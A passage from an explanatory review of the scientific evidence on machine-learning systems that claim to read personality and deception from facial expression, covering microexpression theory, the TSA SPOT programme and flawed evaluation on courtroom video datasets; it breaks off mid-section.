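# Inferring Personality and Deception from Facial Expression by Machine Learning: The Scientific Evidence

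## What these systems infer and how their claims are tested

Some machine-learning systems take a webcam clip of a person's face and return a judgement about that person, such as a conscientiousness score of 3.8 out of 5 or the label "deceptive". Employers use automated scoring of recorded interviews to screen applicants, and the European Union has funded a lie detector for travellers at its land borders. In a typical study, *Beyond traditional interviews*, Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) had 710 people record answers to eight questions in a mock job interview without a live interviewer. Software extracted the words, facial expressions and voice characteristics from the videos to score extraversion and conscientiousness. To check the computer's scores, the researchers also collected personality descriptions from the participants themselves and from observers.

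The Big Five, psychologists' standard description of personality, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Deep Personality Trait Recognition*, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2022) describe conscientiousness with words such as "responsible" and "organized", and neuroticism with words such as "tense" and "anxious".

A program trained on labelled clips will return a conscientiousness score for any new clip, whether or not faces carry any information about conscientiousness. The score alone is therefore not evidence that they do.

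### What the camera records

A picture of a face contains three kinds of information. The first is the face's fixed shape, such as the width of the jaw, the set of the eyes and the length of the nose. The second is the expression, which the facial muscles produce and can change within a fraction of a second. The third is everything the person or the photographer chose, such as the haircut, the glasses, the tilt of the head, the lighting and which photograph to upload.

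It matters which of these a model has picked up. People cannot change a score based on bone structure. A score based on lighting and grooming may still be partly accurate, since an organised person may well take more care over how they look on a webcam, but it would probably be much less accurate on passport photographs, and applicants could raise it with better lighting.

To study facial shape alone, researchers generally have to take the photographs themselves. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, photographed everyone from the same distance against a uniform background, asked for a neutral expression, and cropped out hair and earrings. Large machine-learning studies tend to use pictures that people uploaded of themselves.

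A neutral face can seem to show an expression. According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), people find a resting face more trustworthy if it seems to smile very slightly. *Machine learning study identifies facial features that are central to first impressions* (Ellwood, 2021) reports a comparison of seven classes of facial characteristics, in which resemblance to an emotional expression was the strongest predictor of how trustworthy and how dominant a stranger seemed. Someone whose mouth naturally turns down may look sour to other people for life, and a model trained on people's impressions will learn to associate that mouth shape with sourness.

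Physiognomy is the old practice of reading character from the fixed shape of the face. Its best-known champion in the eighteenth century was the Swiss writer Johann Kaspar Lavater, who held that people are handsome in proportion to their moral goodness. His critic Georg Christoph Lichtenberg defined the practice in 1778 to exclude "all temporary signs of emotions". Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) quote that definition in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, their critique of the practice's machine-learning revival. Lichtenberg complained that nobody could explain how a nose could be related to character, and asked whether pressing a man's nose flat would give him the vice associated with flat noses. A century later, the Italian Cesare Lombroso still claimed to recognise a "born criminal type" by the structure of the face.

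### Emotions, lies, traits and a tendency to lie

These systems try to infer emotions, lies and personality traits, which differ in kind and in how long they last. An emotion, such as fear, is a momentary state. A lie is an event in which a person says something they believe to be false. A trait, such as conscientiousness, lasts for years. A general tendency to lie would also be a trait, and it is probably what an employer has in mind when asking whether an applicant is honest.

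Some studies infer lying from emotion. *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* looks for fear in the faces of players in a high-stakes game show, using action units, which are coded movements of one facial muscle or muscle group. The unit that best separated lies from truths was number 20, which stretches the lips sideways. But fear is not a reliable sign of lying, because a truthful person who badly wants to be believed also has reason to be afraid. Bond and DePaulo (2006) found some sign of this in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, which pools decades of lie-detection experiments. Viewers of silent video judged unmotivated speakers truthful 54% of the time, and speakers with a special motive to convince only 47% of the time. Bond and DePaulo suspect that fear of disbelief makes people resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying.

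Research on deception has mostly tested single lies, and the design of the recordings often makes it impossible to test anything else. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SVC 2025*, chose the Miami University Deception Detection Database as one of the collections for a lie-detection competition. It contains four videos of each of 80 people. In two, they truthfully describe someone they like and someone they dislike. In the other two, they lie by claiming to dislike someone they like and to like someone they dislike. Everyone lies in exactly half of their videos, so being able to identify habitual liars would not improve a model's score.

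Psychologists use questionnaires to measure something close to a general tendency to lie. HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, includes Honesty-Humility, "the tendency to be fair and genuine in dealing with others". *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that people who score low on this trait behave more dishonestly. No known study validates a facial measure of such a tendency. A convincing study would have to record how often each person lies across several occasions and show that facial scores predict this for people outside the training data.

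Several studies are relevant to the question but do not answer it. One line of work examines the ratio of facial width to height. *How components of facial width to height ratio differently contribute* describes claims that men with wide faces deceive and cheat more, as well as later studies that failed to replicate the link between the ratio and behaviour. *A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch?* combined survey answers from more than 1,000 business executives with answers from people who knew them well, to guard against flattering self-descriptions. It found very little evidence that the ratio predicts antisocial tendencies.

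Jaeger and colleagues measured trustworthiness directly from behaviour. The 31 people in their neutral photographs had each played five rounds of a game in which a partner could send them 10 Swiss francs. The sum was tripled, and the recipient decided how much of the 30 francs to return. The average amount returned was the measure of trustworthiness. Another 131 students used the photographs to decide, for real money, whom to trust. Their decisions were unrelated to how much the people photographed had returned. A second study, which paid 266 students for correct predictions, also found no relation, and leaving the hair visible did not improve the predictions. Jaeger and colleagues also cite an argument from earlier critics that if a facial feature did identify trustworthy people, selfish people with that feature would profit from others' trust, and the feature would soon stop being a reliable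 sign. None of this rules out a signal too faint for people to detect, and the sample of 31 faces is small.

*Internalized impressions*, by contrast, links an untrustworthy appearance to deceptive behaviour through people's expectations of how others will judge them. On this account, strangers agree closely on which faces look untrustworthy and treat people with those faces accordingly throughout their lives, which helps to bring about the behaviour they expected. If that is right, a facial honesty score would reflect the effects of prejudice, and acting on the score would add to them.

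The closest machine-learning study is *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to predict how much each applicant later admitted to inventing achievements or covering up unwelcome facts, using facial and head movements from real recorded interviews at a Taiwanese company. This measures the degree of each person's deception, whereas most studies label each statement as deceptive or not. But it covers only one interview of about fifteen minutes, so it falls far short of measuring a lasting disposition.

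### From video to score

The Suen study also shows how the usual pipeline works. The program first finds the face in each frame and marks landmarks on it. Suen and colleagues used a Google tool that places 468 three-dimensional points, then rotated and rescaled each frame so that the corners of the eyes lined up. Without that correction, the face would appear to grow when the person leaned towards the camera.

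Next, the program has to describe the face in numbers. Many systems use action units to describe each frame as a list of muscle movements and their strengths. Others have a neural network learn the description. The model in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* reduces each photograph to 128 numbers, and a second network turns those into five trait scores. Learned features can capture patterns that no one thought to code, but they have no labels, so it isn't obvious whether a given number reflects the shape of a chin or the brightness of a room.

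The developers then train the model on the numbers for many clips, together with a label for each clip. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs come close to the labels. After training, the developers keep the weights fixed and run the model on clips they held back.

The clips used for testing should come from people who appear nowhere in the training data. Suen and colleagues had about 15 minutes of video from each of 121 applicants. They cut every recording into five-minute clips, starting a new one each minute, so neighbouring clips share four minutes of footage. This produced 11 clips per person and 1,331 in all, and they randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to testing. They do not report keeping each applicant's clips in the same set. If the clips were not kept together, nearly every face in the test set had also appeared in training with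 the same label, and a network could do very well just by recognising people.

The results are consistent with that worry. In the main evaluation, the model's scores correlated with the applicants' own reports at .89 to .96 (1 would be a perfect straight-line match). For 30 new applicants whose videos had not been used in the modelling, the correlations fell to between .53 and .72. The paper's headline claim, that the model explains 91% of the variance in honest tactics and 84% in deceptive tactics, is based on the main evaluation. The lower correlations correspond to between 28% and 52%. The sample of 30 is also small, so a correlation of .53 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .2 to .75. Still, professional interviewers' ratings of the same 30 recordings correlated with the applicants' reports at only −.26 to .15, so the model's lower correlations would be impressive if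 they held up in a larger group.

Testing a system on new applicants to the same company, on the same interview platform, is a fairly easy test. In a harder cross-dataset test, developers train the system on one collection of recordings and test it on another with different cameras, speakers and reasons for lying. Lin and colleagues designed their competition to test this. Twenty-one teams took part, using audio as well as video features, and the winner labelled 62.4% of the items correctly in the second phase.

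### Where the labels come from

A model learns to reproduce its labels, so it matters who supplied them. For personality, the label often comes from a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves, and they may flatter themselves or not know themselves well. Suen and colleagues asked applicants how much they had made up, arguing fairly that only the applicants know, and promised to keep the answers from anyone who might influence the hiring decision. Their check on those answers is odd because it uses one facial inference to support another. They ran the interviews through an earlier facial model that estimates the Big Five, and took it as support that applicants whom this model scored as more neurotic and less extraverted admitted to making up more.

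Many datasets use strangers' ratings instead. ChaLearn First Impressions, described in a survey by Zhao and colleagues, consists of 10,000 fifteen-second clips of YouTube users talking to the camera. Its Big Five scores record other people's impressions of the speakers, known as apparent personality. If those impressions were all wrong, a model could match the scores perfectly and still be wrong about every person in the set. Zhao and colleagues warn that such subjective annotation may make the trained models less reliable.

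The most reliable labels for lies come from experiments in which researchers tell people to lie, because the researchers then know which statements are false. But the speakers have permission to lie and usually have little to lose. Such studies can also be very small. Andrews and colleagues describe a lie detector for remote job interviews with high reported accuracy on its four participants. Court cases have higher stakes. One collection in Lin and colleagues' competition contains 121 clips from trials and related footage, labeled by verdicts and exonerations. These labels can be wrong about individual statements, because a guilty defendant can say many true things on the stand and a court can convict an innocent one.

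Sometimes nobody outside the project can tell what the labels mean. Andrews and colleagues discuss a system that sorts faces from the web into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal", with a reported accuracy of 89.5%. Its developers do not explain how they labelled the faces, so the figure measures agreement with an unknown procedure. The same limit applies, less obviously, to every system here, because the evidence that a model works can be no stronger than the evidence that its labels are correct.

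### What the numbers mean

**Accuracy** is the share of cases a classifier labels correctly:

accuracy = (lies called lies + truths called truths) ÷ all statements

A program that labels 60 of 100 statements correctly has an accuracy of 60%. Guessing gives about 50% when there are equal numbers of lies and truths, but when the numbers are unequal, a program that can't detect lies can still score well by always giving the more common answer. Lin and colleagues evaluated entries in the first stage of their competition on Box of Lies, an existing collection of clips from a television game. Of its 1,049 statements, 862 are lies, so a program that answered "lie" every time would score 82%.

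**Correlation**, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who score higher for extraversion on a questionnaire also tend to get higher extraversion scores from the computer, and 0 if the two sets of scores have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. An r of .3, which is respectable in psychology, gives 9%.

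**Construct validity** is evidence that a score measures the trait or state it is named after. A computer's conscientiousness score should rise more with other measures of conscientiousness than with good looks. It should also be fairly stable over time, as traits are. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that their scores were only somewhat stable over seven months, below the standard for personnel selection. Validity also depends on the labels a model learns from. SIOP's *Research brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) automated video interview personality assessments*, from the professional society for workplace psychology, reports some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' descriptions of people's personalities rather than on people's descriptions of themselves. It still advises employers to proceed cautiously.

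**Criterion validity** is evidence that a score predicts an outcome someone cares about, such as job performance. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an average correlation of .24 across samples from five organisations, which means the scores account for about 6% of the variation in the outcome. That figure is for automated interview scores overall and does not show how much, if anything, the face contributed. A score can have criterion validity without construct validity. For example, if a "conscientiousness" score really reflected the quality of an applicant's webcam, and better-off applicants had better webcams and did better at work, the score would predict performance without measuring conscientiousness.

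The webcam in that example is a **confound**, something that differs between the people being compared and that a model can use in place of the trait. Body weight is a real confound in research on face width. *How components of facial width to height ratio differently contribute* cites work in which hockey players' body weight predicted aggression and their face width-to-height ratio did not. PsyPost's *Why a popular facial measurement fails to predict male dominance* describes a later finding that heavier people have larger ratios, which suggests that earlier links between wide faces and aggression may have come from body size.

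The **base rate** is how common the thing being detected is among the people tested. Suppose a lie detector correctly classifies 80% of liars and 80% of truthful people, and that one traveller in a hundred lies. Out of 10,000 travellers, it would flag 80 of the 100 liars and 1,980 of the 9,900 who told the truth, so only about one flagged traveller in 26 would be a liar. Experiments rarely have such a low base rate. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's data, exactly half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the data and examines the consequences of this convention.

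### How well people spot lies

Papers on automated lie detection usually compare their systems with human judges, whose accuracy they quote as 54%. That figure comes from Bond and DePaulo, who pooled 206 documents with 24,483 judges. The judges did not know the speakers and decided in real time, without special training or equipment. They correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, an average of 54%. Part of the gap between truths and lies comes from a general tendency to believe people, as judges called more than half of all statements true.

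The paper treats 54% accuracy as somewhat better than it sounds. Measured against how much judges differ from one another, their ability to tell lies from truths is about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the standards of social psychology. Results also varied between studies, with group averages ranging from 31% to 73%, and much of that variation came from studies with few judgements. A program that scores 70% on a few dozen clips has therefore not clearly outperformed human judges.

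The 54% is also the wrong comparison for software that works from the face alone, because most of the judges could hear what the speaker said. Judges with only sound averaged 53%, and those with silent video averaged 50.5%. When the video showed only the face, judgements of lies and truths differed by a negligible 0.01 standard deviations. Psychologists have also looked for the cues themselves, but as of 2020, *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* identified no reliable non-verbal sign of lying. Much of the case for automated lie detection rests on the possibility that a camera can register movements too quick or too slight for a human observer.

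## The theory that lies leak through the face, and its use at US airports

The claim that people make very brief facial expressions, and that these give liars away, goes back to psychotherapy. In the 1960s, researchers reviewing recordings of patients noticed flashes of expression that were visible mostly in slow motion. Ekman and Friesen (1969), in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, made these flashes part of a general theory of how people reveal what they are hiding. Developers of automatic facial lie detectors still cite this leakage hypothesis more often than any other theory. The US government spent an estimated $1.5 billion on an airport programme that applied related ideas.

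### What Ekman and Friesen proposed

Ekman and Friesen distinguished leakage, which reveals what a person is hiding, from a deception clue, which reveals only that the person is hiding something. A flash of anger on the face of someone who claims to be calm would be leakage. A smile that lasts too long would be a deception clue, because it suggests that the person is pretending but doesn't show what they feel.

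Ekman and Friesen argued that the face leaks because expressions form quickly. An ordinary expression often lasts about half a second and can begin before the person is aware of it. Someone who then notices it will cut it short or cover it with another expression, often an opposite one. This leaves a microexpression, which may be a fragment of the original expression or the whole of it compressed into a much shorter time. They wrote that untrained observers usually overlook microexpressions, while expert clinicians can read them at normal speed.

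Ekman and Friesen wrote that the face is "equipped to lie the most and leak the most". They expected it to mislead an ordinary viewer, because people hear comments on their faces all their lives and learn to control their expressions. Hardly anyone remarks on another person's feet, so Ekman and Friesen expected legs and feet to give away a good deal. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who see only a face can't tell lies from truths. The theory predicts this result, but it would also be expected if the face gave nothing away.

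The theory covers only lies that matter to the liar. Ekman and Friesen's example of a very difficult deception is a murderer testifying before a jury, and they set aside white lies and casual games. In most experiments, students tell lies with little at stake, so defenders of the theory can reasonably argue that those experiments do not test it.

A camera can catch a liar in this way only if three things are true. Lying has to arouse an emotion that telling the truth in the same situation does not. The emotion has to move muscles that the liar cannot hold still. And the movement has to indicate that emotion rather than concentration, embarrassment or an itch. According to the US National Academies, the key assumption is that a person who knowingly lies "enters a psychological state that differs" from the state of someone telling the truth.

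Each step in this chain adds uncertainty. If seven in ten liars feel afraid, and three in ten frightened people show fear on their faces, only about one in five liars would show fear. That sign would be useful only if truthful people showed it much less often. Ekman and Friesen illustrated their theory with psychiatric interviews, which could not establish any of these proportions.

### Whether liars look different

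*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) pooled experiments that compared the behaviour of liars and truth-tellers, gathering 1,338 estimates covering 158 cues. Most of the cues had no relation to lying, and the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was a tenth of a standard deviation. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) reports that only 14 of the 50 cues that researchers had studied repeatedly differed significantly between lies and truths. The strongest was how direct, relevant and personal the answers sounded, which a silent camera cannot record.

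Defenders of nonverbal lie detection object that sceptical reviews keep returning to this one analysis, which is more than twenty years old and tested the cues one at a time. The point about single cues is fair, but the estimates may well be too high rather than too low. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke asked why a few cues have large reported effects. Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, and when a real difference is tiny, a small study will usually detect it only by overestimating it. Luke simulated research under these conditions and found that they could greatly inflate the apparent strength of a cue. He concluded that the literature is often too uninformative to show whether a particular cue is real.

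The weakness of the cues also helps to explain why people are poor lie detectors. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded from four meta-analyses that people fail mainly because there are few good signs to find, rather than because they look for the wrong ones, which better training would help to correct. A camera that measures the same behaviour more carefully would face the same problem.

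Liars may also have to think harder than truthful people, and may put more effort into appearing honest, as *Nonverbal cues to deception* explains in introducing a mock-crime experiment with Chinese participants. Either could change their behaviour even if they feel no fear or guilt. But truthful people under suspicion also have reason to think hard and to try to appear honest. Patterson and colleagues add that a repeat offender may even be calmer in an interrogation than an innocent person.

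Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu (2023), in *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception*, used software to measure action units in a game where some players told the truth but wanted their opponents to think they were lying. These players made stronger and longer-lasting facial movements than players who were lying or plainly telling the truth. They were acting out the popular image of a liar, and a system that had learned to associate strong facial activity with deception would have mistaken them for liars.

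Some researchers now look for signs of deception in the eyes instead. In *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, participants conceal a chosen card, or pretend to have chosen another, while facing a person who tries to read their eyes. The paper opens by acknowledging that reliable methods for detecting deception "have yet to be developed".

### How often microexpressions appear

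The microexpression became prominent as an explanation for why untrained viewers could not tell from student nurses' faces when they were lying. Ekman and Friesen had recorded the nurses in two tasks. In one, the nurses watched a pleasant film and described their reactions truthfully. In the other, they watched film of amputations and severe burns while hiding their distress. Ekman and Friesen suggested that the revealing movements were too brief for the untrained viewers to notice, and reported that four experienced facial analysts had judged most of the recordings correctly.

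Patterson and colleagues object that the report of this success omitted the procedure, criteria and detailed results, and gave no assurance that the analysts were unaware of the right answers. The experiment also confounded lying with hostile questioning. In the deceptive condition the interviewer asked questions such as "Do you think I believe you?", which might have changed the students' faces even if lying had no effect.

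Independent tests came only decades later. In *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images. The participants responded to each image with a genuine expression, or faked an emotion, hid one, or covered one with another. The researchers examined 697 expressions frame by frame, 104,550 frames in all, and counted as a microexpression anything that lasted between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second. They found microexpressions in only about 14 of the expressions (2%), and some of these occurred when the participants were being genuine.

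The same experiment gave some support to the broader idea of leakage. When people masked one emotion with another, their faces showed more inconsistent expressions than when they responded genuinely. A follow-up by the same laboratory, with 1,711 expressions, found that leakage lasted longer when participants masked an intense emotion than when they masked a mild one, which suggests that strong feelings are harder to hide. But only a quarter of the participants showed a microexpression, and every one was partial. None involved the upper and lower face together, so software looking for the complete microexpressions described in textbooks would have found none.

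In one mock-crime experiment, brief negative expressions during a screening interview did distinguish people lying about a planned malicious act from people telling the truth. But these expressions lasted up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, at least twice the limit that Porter and ten Brinke used. A half-second "microexpression" is about as long as Ekman and Friesen's ordinary expression, so there is less reason to think that seeing it requires slow-motion replay or a fast camera.

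Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Porter said in Dalhousie University's *Where the truth lies* (2008) that with a really important lie, such as one to avoid life imprisonment, "the lie will be revealed anyway", because nobody can completely control their face. *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) examined such lies by coding 74,731 frames of footage of 78 people pleading on television for the return of a missing relative. About half of them were later found to have killed the person. The killers were worse at simulating grief and showed traces of happiness. But these were full expressions that lasted around a second or longer, and microexpressions did not differ between the honest and deceptive pleaders. Four cues together (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words, and tentative phrases such as "I guess") distinguished truthful from deceptive appeals with 90%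 accuracy.

That figure came from the same appeals in which the researchers had found the cues. More than a decade later, ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) tested the cues on new cases in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed its plan before anyone knew the results. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, only some of the cues appeared again, and overall they did no better than chance. This is about as direct a test as the theory has had, because the lies were serious, the setting was the same, and the lead researcher had good reason to hope that the cues would work. Some of the four cues may still be real, and ten Brinke suggests that lie detection may need a more personalised approach.

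Training people to see microexpressions has not helped them detect lies either. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019), in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, randomly assigned 90 people to a commercial training course called METT, a bogus course, or no training. Each person then judged five videos of people lying or telling the truth. The METT group did no better than the others, and Patterson and colleagues note that its accuracy was slightly below chance. With about 30 people in each group and five judgements from each person, the study could have missed an improvement of several percentage points, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for videos like these. If microexpressions are as rare as the laboratory studies suggest, the videos may have contained hardly any to spot.

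### From a facial movement to an emotion

Even a system that detected every facial movement would have to interpret what it detected. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviewed research on whether people's faces reveal emotions such as anger, fear and sadness. It found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. That is more often than chance, so a scowl is some evidence of anger. But a system that identified anger by scowls would miss most angry people and flag people who scowl when they concentrate.

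People can badly misjudge what a camera will record on their own faces, as an experiment described by Patterson and colleagues shows. Participants entered a laboratory through a plain corridor. While they were inside, the experimenters moved the walls, so that the same door now led into a small bright green room with a red office chair. Almost all the participants said they were surprised when they left and thought their faces had shown it, but only 5% had made the standard surprised face.

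Patterson and colleagues raise a further difficulty, citing fieldwork outside industrialised societies in which Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea interpreted the standard face of "fear" as a threat. The researchers favour the view that people use their faces to influence one another. On this view, a scowl pushes someone to back down, whether or not the person scowling is angry. A microexpression would be a sign of conflicting intentions rather than evidence of a lie, as when a parent briefly smiles while scolding a child for raiding the cookie jar. Fridlund, a co-author, developed this account, so the paper is both a review of a long dispute and a case for one side of it.

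The best evidence on the other side comes from machine learning. For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise 16 types of expression and ran it on six million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sporting events, across 12 regions. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary local conventions.

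However, Cowen and colleagues measured the situations in which expressions occurred and had no record of what the people in the videos felt. Their result is also compatible with Barrett's, because an expression can be more common at weddings than in other situations worldwide and still be absent from most of the happy faces at any one wedding. Detecting a lie requires judging one person at one moment, and that person may be trying to hide the relevant emotion.

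### Behaviour detection officers at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens passengers at US airports, introduced Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2006. Human officers, not machine-learning software, watched people as they approached the checkpoint and compared their behaviour with a checklist. Patterson and colleagues report that the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports at its height.

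The checklist had 92 items, and many had nothing to do with the face. Officers looked for exaggerated yawning, a bobbing Adam's apple, throat clearing, rapid blinking, hand-wringing, whistling, and more complaining than usual about the screening process. A pale face on a man who had recently shaved also counted. The checklist's connection with Ekman and Friesen's theory was the assumption that a person with hostile plans would fear discovery and show it. The link to microexpressions was more direct. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *lie to me* (2019), Jordan and colleagues write that training in recognising them made up a large part of the screening system, but that they knew of no research on whether METT improved security screening.

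In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence. It drew on meta-analyses covering some 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour with accuracy at or slightly above chance. The GAO concluded that decades of published research "called into question the scientific basis for TSA's behavior detection activities", and recommended that the TSA limit future funding for the programme.

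The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, rejected the recommendation. It disputed the GAO's reading of the research and defended its own 2011 validation study, which had compared passengers selected by SPOT officers with passengers selected at random. The officers' selections led more often to arrests or to discoveries such as prohibited items or fraudulent documents. The GAO considered the study's methods too weak to show that the programme worked. Even a sound study with this design would not have shown that officers could detect terrorists, because someone carrying drugs or a false passport is not necessarily planning an attack. Terrorists are so rare among air passengers that neither the department nor the GAO could directly measure how well officers detected them.

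By 2017 the TSA had cut its list to 36 indicators. When the GAO asked what evidence supported them, the TSA gave it 178 sources. The GAO judged that only three were original research that provided valid evidence, and that these three supported only some of the indicators. The TSA also had at least one paper with contrary evidence in its files, Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis. The copy published by the American Civil Liberties Union carries a TSA document stamp.

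SPOT is weaker evidence about cameras than about checklists, because an officer watching a queue cannot replay a face frame by frame, and most of the behaviours on the list were never part of the leakage hypothesis. The agency deployed thousands of officers before it had shown that their indicators distinguished dangerous passengers from harmless ones, and a decade later it still could not show this for most of the indicators.

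### Many faint cues, or none

A computer does have one clear advantage over an officer with a checklist. It can measure dozens of movements in every frame and combine them in the same way each time. If a cue differs between lies and truths by *d* standard deviations, and follows a bell curve in both groups, the best accuracy it can give with equal numbers of lies and truths is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With *n* equally strong cues that vary independently of one another, the combined difference is

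*d* (combined) = *d* × √*n*

A single cue with the median difference in DePaulo's data (*d* = 0.1) gives an accuracy of 52%. Combining 25 such cues gives 60%, and combining 100 gives 69%. A machine could therefore be useful even though no single cue is much use.

Real facial cues are unlikely to be independent, since a nervous person may blink, press their lips together and raise their brows at once. If every pair of cues had a correlation of .1 among liars and among truth-tellers, the 100 cues would give an accuracy of only 56%, and adding more cues would hardly raise it.

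The program also has to learn from examples whether each cue suggests lying or honesty, and how much weight to give it. With a few dozen speakers and 100 measurements, some measurements will separate liars from truth-tellers by chance, and the program will rely on them. Its accuracy will then drop when it is used on new people, as the accuracy of the four cues from the televised appeals did. Larger collections of recordings would reduce this problem. A computer could also compare people with earlier footage of themselves, in line with ten Brinke's suggestion, but a border guard or a recruiter will rarely have footage in which a stranger is known to be telling the truth.

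Measuring more movements does not help if the cues are absent, because multiplying a *d* of zero by √*n* still gives zero. A faster or sharper camera would help only if liars and truth-tellers differed in some movement that earlier researchers could not see. If they do not differ, a program that beats chance on a set of recordings must have done so through a lucky sample or some other difference between the clips, such as the hostile questions that only the lying nurses had to answer.

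## Courtroom videos as a test of automated lie detection

In 2015, Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues released the Real-life Trial dataset, a public collection of 121 short videos of defendants and witnesses, drawn from criminal trials and related footage. It became the standard test for programs that detect lies from video because its speakers had a great deal to lose. If the leakage hypothesis is right, high-stakes lies like theirs should show most clearly on the face. Researchers have reported accuracies of up to 100% on the clips. But features of the collection let a program score well without detecting lies, and programs trained on one set of recordings usually do only a little better than guessing on another.

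### The clips and their labels

The clips last 28 seconds on average and show 56 people, 21 women and 35 men. According to Lin and colleagues, they include testimony from famous trials, such as that of Jodi Arias, whom an Arizona jury convicted of murder in 2013. Others show defendants in television programmes about crime, or exonerated people from the Innocence Project, which works to free the wrongly convicted. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues labelled 61 clips deceptive and 60 truthful, mainly by how the cases ended. *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021) describes the basis for the labels slightly differently, as police testimony and trial information.

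A guilty verdict is a doubtful label for a single statement, because guilty defendants also say true things. A jury decides whether the prosecution has proved a charge, not whether each statement in the testimony is true. An acquittal is even less informative, because it means only that the prosecution failed to prove its case, and the defendant may still have lied throughout. A false statement is also not always a lie, because witnesses can misremember.

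Labels based on verdicts can change over time. Courts once convicted the exonerated speakers, so anyone going by those verdicts would have labelled their denials as lies. Exonerated people recounting a past injustice also face different questions from defendants under cross-examination and have different things to fear, so the two groups' faces might differ even if both were being honest.

If one in ten videos were mislabelled, a perfect lie detector would agree with only 90% of the labels. A score near 100% therefore means either that the labels contain almost no errors, or that the program has learned to recognise something that correlates with the outcome of the case and so reproduces the errors too.

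### Reported accuracies

According to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), Pérez-Rosas and colleagues reported accuracies of 60% to 75%, depending on the features and the algorithm. Facial features were the most useful. However, people had coded the expressions and gestures by hand, so the result did not show that software could extract them from courtroom footage. *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, a follow-up by Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, presents such models as a possible aid to decisions in court.

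Later studies reported much higher figures. In *Can lies be faked?*, Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022) list 18 results on the courtroom clips from video alone, ranging from 57.4% to 100%, with six above 90%. They note "vague methodology" beside the 100% result. Three people who judged the same clips averaged 46.5% on silent video and 56.5% when they also had the sound and a transcript.

Similar methods have produced different scores. Two of the listed studies used a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to analyze action units, and one scored 67.2% and the other 76.8%. Part of the variation may come from the choice of clips. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) discarded 40 of the 121 clips because the software could not locate the facial landmarks or the camera was not on the speaker. Camara and colleagues kept 110. A court using such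 a system would have to decide how to handle testimony the system could not process.

Results vary just as much in the wider literature. *Deception detection with machine learning*, a systematic review that also covers voice and language, found reported performance from 51% to 100%, with 19 works above 90%. A 2024 review of 28 studies that used facial features found more modest averages, from 61.87% to 72.93% depending on the type of classifier. The datasets averaged just 52 people.

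The 2024 reviewers could not combine these results in a meta-analysis, because the studies did not supply confusion matrices. A confusion matrix is a table of how many lies and how many truths a program got right and wrong. Accuracy alone hides this. Suppose that two programs each judge 60 lies and 60 truths, and both get 84 right, for an accuracy of 70%. One catches 42 lies and clears 42 truthful speakers. The other catches 58 lies but clears only 26 truthful speakers, and so accuses 34 people falsely. Meta-analysts would compare the programs by their odds ratios:

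odds ratio = (lies called lies × truths called truths) ÷ (lies called truths × truths called lies)

The ratio is 5.4 for the first program and 22.2 for the second, although they are equally accurate. Without the four counts, nobody can calculate the ratio or its margin of error, and a court cannot tell how often the program would wrongly classify an honest witness as lying.

### How a program can score well without detecting lies

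The 121 clips come from far fewer people, some of whom appear many times. Camara and colleagues removed unsuitable clips and found that 21 of the remaining 110 showed the same speaker. A label based on a trial's outcome will probably be the same for most clips of the same defendant. If those clips are split between training and testing, a program could label the test clips correctly by recognising the person, which was also a concern in the Suen study, or by recognising the clothes or the courtroom.

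The original tests used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a program on all the examples but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every example. This makes good use of scarce data. But if the researchers hold out one clip at a time rather than one speaker, a program tested on any of those 21 clips has been trained on the other 20 clips of the same person.

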